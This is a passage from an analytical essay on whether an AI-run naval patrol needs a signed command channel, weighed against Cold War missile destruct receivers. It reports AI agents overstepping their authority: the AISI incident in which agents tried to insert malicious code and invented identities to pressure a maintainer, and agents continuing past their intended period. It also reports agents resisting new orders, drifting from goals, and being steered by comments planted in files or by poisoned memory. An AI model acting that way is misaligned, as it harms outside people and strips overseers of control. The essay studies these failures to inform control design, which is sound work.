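Frankel also asked retired submarine commanders for their views. At the time, naval missiles had no *permissive action links*, the code locks that prevent a crew from firing a weapon without permission. The commanders firmly opposed such locks and were very uncomfortable with destruct receivers, mainly because both might make the weapons more complex and less reliable. If forced to choose, some preferred the receiver because it acted only after a commander had done his job, whereas a lock could stop him from firing.

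Frankel gives no estimate of how often a receiver would destroy a missile by mistake. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each of 400 missiles, independently of the others. The average loss in a full launch is then 0.4 missiles, which would make little military difference. Now suppose instead that an enemy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering all 400 at once. The average loss is the same, but if that happens, the country loses its entire silo force. SAC's objection was about this second risk. Frankel's odds against guessing a code don't measure it, because the likely causes are a theft of many codes or a flaw in a part that every missile shares. A separate code for each missile would make the theft harder, but it would not help if someone had tampered with the receivers in the factory.

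People who distrust a safeguard may find a way round it. A former Minuteman launch officer, quoted in *how likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, recalls that SAC set the launch locks on its missiles to all zeros. He says the command worried less about unauthorised launches than about the locks interfering with a wartime order, and that in the 1970s crews used a checklist to confirm that every digit was still zero. If this one recollection is right, a command that disliked destruct receivers could have neutralised them in a similar way, for example by sending the disable code in peacetime.

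*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) reports that the Navy eventually accepted locks, adding coded control devices to its Trident missiles in the late 1990s, after a government review of nuclear safeguards in 1990–92. Frankel himself had said that locks would be much cheaper than a destruct system, though he wanted the receiver as an independent second safeguard.

### Later attempts to revive the idea

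The proposal has kept coming back. In 2001, former senator Sam Nunn suggested that the United States, Russia and other countries fit their missiles with self-destruct devices. He argued that this would protect these countries from an accidental launch more cheaply and effectively than missile defences (Cole, 2001, *Strategic Weapons*).

Two years later, a RAND study by Mosher and Lowell Schwartz examined destruct-after-launch devices as one of ten ways to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Under Mosher's timetable, the two countries would begin consultations on the devices at once and deploy a system that worked in mid-course after five to seven years. At the Carnegie Endowment seminar, however, the option he found particularly compelling was a set of sensors around each missile silo that would report launches directly to the other country. Such sensors would carry out part of Frankel's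 first and last steps, detecting the launch and informing the threatened country. They use no abort command that an enemy could steal, but they also cannot stop a missile.

During the Biden administration, Moniz and Nunn, in *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, called for a new government review that would re-examine destruct devices. In 2022, Congress required a review of nuclear safeguards. Any findings it made on destruct devices are not public. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Moniz and Nunn co-chair, states in *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed.

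Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, argue that secure radio links have improved so much that SAC's objection no longer holds. They want Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman III, to include the option to disarm a warhead after launch. Their link would run only from the president to the missile, with keys loaded just before launch. A spy would have little time to steal a key, but Allen and Levin do not explain who would load it. If the launch crew did, a rogue crew could choose a key that nobody else knew. The article also leaves out Frankel's disable code. Allen and Levin concede that their plan assumes nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics.

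A missile could also have an onboard system that triggers self-destruction without an outside command, which would leave no channel to attack. *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*, in The National Interest, reports that the Navy has shown interest in this for test flights. Such a system can detect that a missile has left its course, but not that a rogue commander fired it, because the missile would then fly normally.

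### From missiles to the patrol

The 48-hour patrol could use Frankel's idea of giving the other side something to observe. After a ceasefire order, the vessels could move away from the shipping lanes and broadcast their positions. The other navy could then see for itself that inspections had stopped, rather than having to trust the commander's word.

The disable code is harder to adapt. Frankel can close his channel because the missile's mission is over within half an hour, but if the patrol's vessels stopped listening altogether, no reconfirmation could reach them and "stop and inspect" would lapse within six hours. The navy could instead close part of the channel. Until the vessels returned to port, their controllers would refuse any order that widened the objective. Frankel proposes the reverse, blocking the order to abort so that an attack is certain to go ahead. A thief with the commander's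 key could still prolong the inspections but could not give the vessels a more dangerous task. The commander, however, could not send them to a neighbouring stretch of sea if fighting spread there.

Frankel's calculations don't apply to the patrol. His channel carries one fixed command for under half an hour, and the missile only has to compare two numbers. Someone who steals the code can destroy the missile but cannot aim it at another city. An objective channel carries open-ended orders, which a language model may have to interpret, and the patrol's channel stays open for 48 hours. A thief who can sign those orders can make the vessels do anything that their controllers allow.

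The patrol's problem is easier than SAC's in one respect, because a false "observe only" order can be reversed. SAC had reason to fear even a small chance of a false abort, since nobody can restore a missile that has blown up in flight. After a false "observe only" order, the navy misses some inspections, but the commander can send a new order once the link is working and the key is safe.

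## Whether the channel adds more risk than it removes

Strategic Air Command considered even Frankel's one-command receiver too dangerous. The patrol's designers could likewise leave out their channel or build only part of it.

### Four designs compared

With *no channel*, the vessels leave port with one objective and pursue it for 48 hours. With *expiry only*, the objective ends at a time fixed before departure, and nobody can extend it by radio. A *stop-only channel* carries one signed command, which ends the inspections until the vessels have returned to port. The *full channel* is the one described so far, with update orders and a reconfirmation every six hours. The table assumes accurate clocks and controllers that enforce each design's limits.

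| Design | Forger | Replayer | Jammer | Key thief | How long a stale or drifting objective can persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing once the vessels have sailed | All 48 hours |
| Expiry only | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing once the vessels have sailed | Until the fixed end, such as 6 hours |
| Stop-only channel | Can end the patrol if the vessels accept unsigned stops | Can end the patrol if a stop from an earlier patrol still works | Can block a genuine stop | Can end the patrol but not redirect it | Until a stop arrives, or all 48 hours if none does |
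| Full channel | Can set a false objective if the signature check fails | Can restore an old objective if the freshness check fails | Can force a lapse, or keep the old objective in force until it expires | Can set any objective the controllers allow, and keep renewing it | Up to 6 hours if a jammer blocks the new order; longer if the commander unknowingly renews a drifted agent |

Without a channel, an objective that goes stale at hour 2 does harm for 46 hours. Expiry alone shortens this period, but it also shortens the patrol. With a six-hour limit, the vessels would have to return to port every six hours for new orders. If the inspection area is an hour's sail away, each vessel would inspect ships for only four hours in every six, and the navy would need 50% more vessels to do the same work.

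The last column matters more if objectives often go stale or agents often drift. Staleness depends on outside events such as a ceasefire, so no laboratory can measure a general rate for it. Researchers have measured drift, with mixed results.

### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put AI agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had one goal, such as maximising profit. The agents then received emails and news articles that argued for a competing goal, such as cutting the emissions of the companies in the fund, but didn't order them to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of money an agent put into stocks that suited its goal fell below the share in a run without this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2, and the highest possible score was 1.

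Four models each ran the fund for 30 simulated quarters, with 20 runs per setting. When the goal was stated plainly, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if they were told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if they were told to minimise emissions. Stating the goal more emphatically removed most of this drift. The best model drifted so little in the harder tests that the researchers advised against using those tests to compare future models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

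A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, carried over from the earlier study, drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally followed the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a second simulation, about ordering patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well. On the patrol, a spare planner that reads a drifted planner's log might drift too, so it would be safer for the spare to start from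 the controller's record of the objective.

Agents can also lose a standing rule during a long task, because software periodically replaces the older part of their history with a summary, which may omit the rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with seven models and rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No agent broke its rule with the full history, but after one summary, agents broke it in 30 per cent of runs. A judge model checked a subset of the summaries. In that subset, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38 per cent of those it had dropped. Violations fell back to zero when the software restated the rule after each summary, which added about 47 tokens.

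This remedy needs no link to the commander, because the controller on the patrol can repeat the recorded objective to the planner whenever the planner's memory is shortened.

How precisely the commander writes the order matters too. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent chose people to contact while receiving messages that urged it to reach more of them. It contacted people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated the purpose exactly, and in 13 of 15 when they were vague. In every run where it did so, it had first searched for people it was not allowed to contact. The commander could therefore get an early warning by checking which ships the planner considers, as well as which ones it stops.

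In ordinary work without such pressure, the newest agents seem to drift very little. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls, and found no drift in any agent. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100 to 91.4 per cent towards the end, but nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal. Building a game is very different from a military operation with an active enemy, but the result suggests that the patrol's planner is more likely to have a stale objective than to drift.

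A commander would find it hard to confirm this at sea. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that testers have no accepted criterion for goal drift. In their example, a system that reorders a headquarters' priorities may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the output looks the same in both cases. Where testers cannot produce evidence, Richard, Frase and colleagues suggest governing the remaining uncertainty with set expiry conditions and a named person responsible for it.

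### Overreach in the AISI tests

An agent can do serious harm while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case of this in its August 2026 *Incident Report*. AISI had run agents on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet.

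AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

This was overreach, not goal drift, because the agents were still trying to solve the challenge. The rate is also little evidence about normal use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although other agents overstepped when their instructions were correct.

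*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found overreach in a larger set of tests with no attacker. Each of the 648 tasks had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. The most capable of the 13 models took a shortcut in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. The researchers call their benchmark a stress test and do not offer these figures as rates for ordinary use. People who checked 20 tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 per cent of them.

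One type of overreach in these tests was continuing past the task's intended period, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on about 20 per cent of the tasks. An expiry that relies on the planner to stop itself would therefore be unreliable, which is another reason for the controllers to enforce it.

Giving an agent a new objective does not fix overreach, because the problem is how the agent pursues any objective. Stopping the agent does help, provided someone notices the overreach. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. It shut down the programs and isolated the machines, so it did not have to rely on the agents to obey an order.

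### Whether a drifting agent will accept a new order

An agent that has drifted from one order may also disregard the next. Menon and colleagues tested something close to an update order, which they call goal reversal. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed its goal to cutting emissions and watched it for ten more. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though a version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

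The researchers changed the goal by silently editing the agent's original instructions. A real update would arrive as a new message, which an agent may be more likely to notice. But *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, describes an agent that missed a chat message overriding an earlier rule because it was reading another request.

An agent may also obey a new order only in part. Arike and colleagues had agents pursue a temporary goal and then return to their main one. The agents were more likely to keep investments that suited the temporary goal than to buy new ones that did. A planner that accepts "observe only" might likewise order no new inspections but let a boarding already under way continue.

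The controllers can still refuse an inspection, but they cannot make the planner do the new task well. For a drifted agent, only the restrictive half of the channel is dependable. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents which resist drift may be harder to correct. Developers who train a planner to ignore all pressure to change its goal have to make sure it still accepts a genuine order.

### How often to renew the objective

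The following model compares the harm from stale objectives with the harm from lapses. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and harm is measured in arbitrary units.

Suppose the objective becomes stale at a rate of *d* per hour, and each hour of acting on a stale objective causes harm *h*. The commander renews the objective every *T* hours, correcting it if it is stale. Each renewal has a probability *q* of being blocked, and the resulting lapse causes harm *L*.

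An objective is equally likely to go stale at any point between two renewals, so the vessels act on it for *T*/2 hours on average. This costs *hdT*/2 per hour of patrol. There are 1/*T* renewals per hour, so lapses cost *qL*/*T*. The expected loss per hour is

*hdT*/2 + *qL*/*T*.

A longer interval increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

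*T* = √(2*qL*/(*hd*)).

With *d* = 0.01, *h* = 10, *q* = 0.02 and *L* = 50, the best interval is √20, or about 4.5 hours. The expected loss is then about 0.45 per hour, or 21 over the 48-hour patrol. Small changes to this interval make little difference, and renewing every six hours raises the loss only to about 22. Renewing every hour raises it to about 50, and renewing once a day to about 60.

With no channel, the probability that the objective has gone stale by hour *t* is 1 − e^(−0.01*t*). Adding this up over 48 hours and multiplying by the loss of 10 per hour gives an expected loss of about 99. The channel therefore reduces the expected loss by about 77. If one forged order causes a loss of 1,000, the channel lowers the total expected loss only if the chance of a forgery during the patrol is below about 7.7 per cent.

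This threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. If the objective goes stale a tenth as often, the threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent, even with the interval adjusted for the lower rate. If each hour of wrongful inspection costs 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises to about 92 per cent. A navy that cannot estimate how often its objectives go stale, or how much harm stale objectives do, cannot use the model to decide whether it needs a channel.

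The threshold also holds only if the commander notices every stale objective at the next renewal. If the commander notices only half the time, the average delay triples from *T*/2 to 3*T*/2. The best interval is then about 2.6 hours, and the threshold falls to about 6.2 per cent. The commander would probably notice drift less often than staleness.

A stop-only channel can do better than the full one in this model. Suppose the commander notices a stale objective after two hours and a stop order always gets through. The expected loss is then only about 8, because nothing has to be renewed, so nothing can lapse. If a jammer blocks the stop order for the rest of the patrol, the expected loss returns to 99. Stop-only therefore has the lower expected loss when the chance of such a blockade is below about 15 per cent. The comparison slightly understates the full channel's value, because that channel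 could also carry an update order before the next renewal. It also ignores the value of being able to send the vessels on a new task.

### Where the model fails

In the model, attacks happen at a steady rate, like accidents, but an enemy chooses when to attack. If the commander keeps renewing every 4.5 hours and the enemy blocks more than about 16 per cent of the renewals, the patrol loses more with the channel than without it, even if nobody forges an order. The enemy also decides how much effort to put into stealing a key, so a navy that measures a low rate of theft in peacetime may see it rise just before a war.

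Losses are largest at decisive moments, which can't be seen from an average. Suppose a lapse usually causes a loss of 50 but would cause a loss of 1,000 while a ship carrying weapons passes through. An enemy who blocks that one renewal does far more damage than the channel prevents in an average patrol. The channel can also be most useful at decisive moments. A wrongful inspection probably does the most harm in the first hours of a ceasefire, and without a channel the commander could not prevent it.

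If forty patrols share a key, the channel's total benefit and the damage from a theft both rise about forty-fold, so the threshold stays at 7.7 per cent. But a single theft can now affect every patrol at once. With separate keys, each with a 7.7 per cent chance of being stolen, the navy would expect to lose control of about three patrols. With a shared key at the same risk, it would usually lose none but occasionally lose all forty. A navy that can manage without three patrols may be unable to fight if it loses all forty. If losing them all at once is ten times as bad as losing forty on separate occasions, the threshold falls to about 0.8 per cent. A shared key is also a more valuable target, so the chance of theft is probably higher.

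### The case against a channel

Leaving out the receiver prevents every attack that would go through it, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. This protection doesn't depend on safe keys, correct software or alert officers. With a receiver, the navy has to get all of these right for the whole patrol, because an enemy needs to find only one mistake.

The harms also differ in kind. A stale objective was reasonable when the commander wrote it and does harm by accident. Someone who steals the key can choose the most damaging objective the controllers allow and issue it at the worst moment. A vessel still inspecting ships a day into a ceasefire is a serious problem, but one sent to stop a particular neutral ship in order to start a crisis may be much worse.

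Many of the channel's benefits are available without it. A precise order reduces overreach, a controller that repeats the objective helps keep the agent from forgetting it, and short missions leave less time for it to become outdated. If newer agents rarely drift in ordinary work, and those that do may disregard the next order anyway, there is little reason to accept the risk of a stolen key in order to correct drift.

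### The case for a channel

A vessel cannot detect with its onboard equipment that its government has signed a ceasefire. Without an update channel, the vessels must either ignore the ceasefire or learn of it from other sources, such as news reports and radio traffic. An enemy can forge those too, and they are not digitally signed. A planner that may change its behaviour because of a news report in effect has an unauthenticated update channel.

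An agent without an update channel can also be misled through its other inputs. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 tasks and placed comments arguing against it in the files. The agents received no new orders. In one experiment, the rule favoured speed over a security check, and the comments argued for the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. In another, it went from no violations without the comments to almost constant violations with them. The researchers ran each experiment only ten times and wrote rules that forced an artificial choice, so the results show that such influence is possible but not how common it is.

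Chen found a similar weakness in memory. Two models that had almost always kept their rule after an ordinary summary broke it in around a fifth of runs when an attacker controlled some of the material they read. Omitting the rule from the summary was enough, so the attacker did not need to give a new order. Removing the channel would have prevented neither attack and would have left the agent's owner with no way to correct the result.

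Opponents of the channel can rightly answer that a stolen commander's key is a worse threat than a misled planner, because the planner can still do only what the controllers allow, whereas a thief with the key can change the recorded objective itself. But the controllers on vessels without a channel must enforce limits chosen before departure. If those limits allow inspections, they still allow them throughout a ceasefire, and an enemy can use false reports to choose which ships the vessels stop.

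The choice therefore depends on how much harm the vessels could do within their original limits. An unarmed vessel mapping the seabed could probably sail without a channel, since the main harm from an outdated survey plan is wasted time and fuel. An armed vessel near a ceasefire line can do great harm by following its original order exactly, so its commander needs some way to stop it.

### Making restrictions easy and permissions hard

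The earlier suggestion to require one signature for "observe only" and two for permissive orders is a compromise between these positions. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, similarly argues that a system's permission to act on a critical input should narrow when it can no longer establish that the input is reliable, and that restoring authority should require current evidence.

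As a rough estimate from the earlier figures for three officers, a thief could forge a stop on about 14 per cent of patrols and a permissive order on about 0.7 per cent. If a false stop causes a loss of 50, like any other lapse, and a false permissive order causes a loss of 1,000, each adds an expected loss of about 7. If one officer could sign permissive orders as well, the expected loss from those alone would be about 143, nearly twice the loss the channel prevents. The compromise makes a genuine stop more likely to go out when some officers are unreachable.

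The expected loss rises if the thief repeats the attack before the vessels reject the stolen key. Ten false stops on each affected patrol would raise it to about 71. That loss and the risk of a false permissive order would together cancel the channel's entire saving. The compromise therefore works only if headquarters can revoke a key quickly.

A stop signed by one officer has to last until two officers lift it, so the navy must accept some loss from forged stops. If a stop expired after an hour or two unless a second officer confirmed it, a forged one would do less damage, but an enemy could block the confirmation of a real one and make the vessels resume inspections during a ceasefire.

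Changes that are meant to be easy should require fewer signatures, but always at least one. In experiments by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way much more readily to comments that appealed to security or privacy than to comments against them. These models already apply a version of the compromise, but without checking who is asking. The researchers warn that someone with access to the files could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions. Grok Code Fast 1 gave way to comments against privacy, so a designer cannot count on a model to err on the side of caution.

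Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access to their systems and stopped all activity. It recommends testing agents as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. Such a drill would be useful before the patrol leaves port, but vessels that obeyed a stop order from anyone would also pass it. The navy should also test that the vessels carry on when someone without a key orders them to stop.
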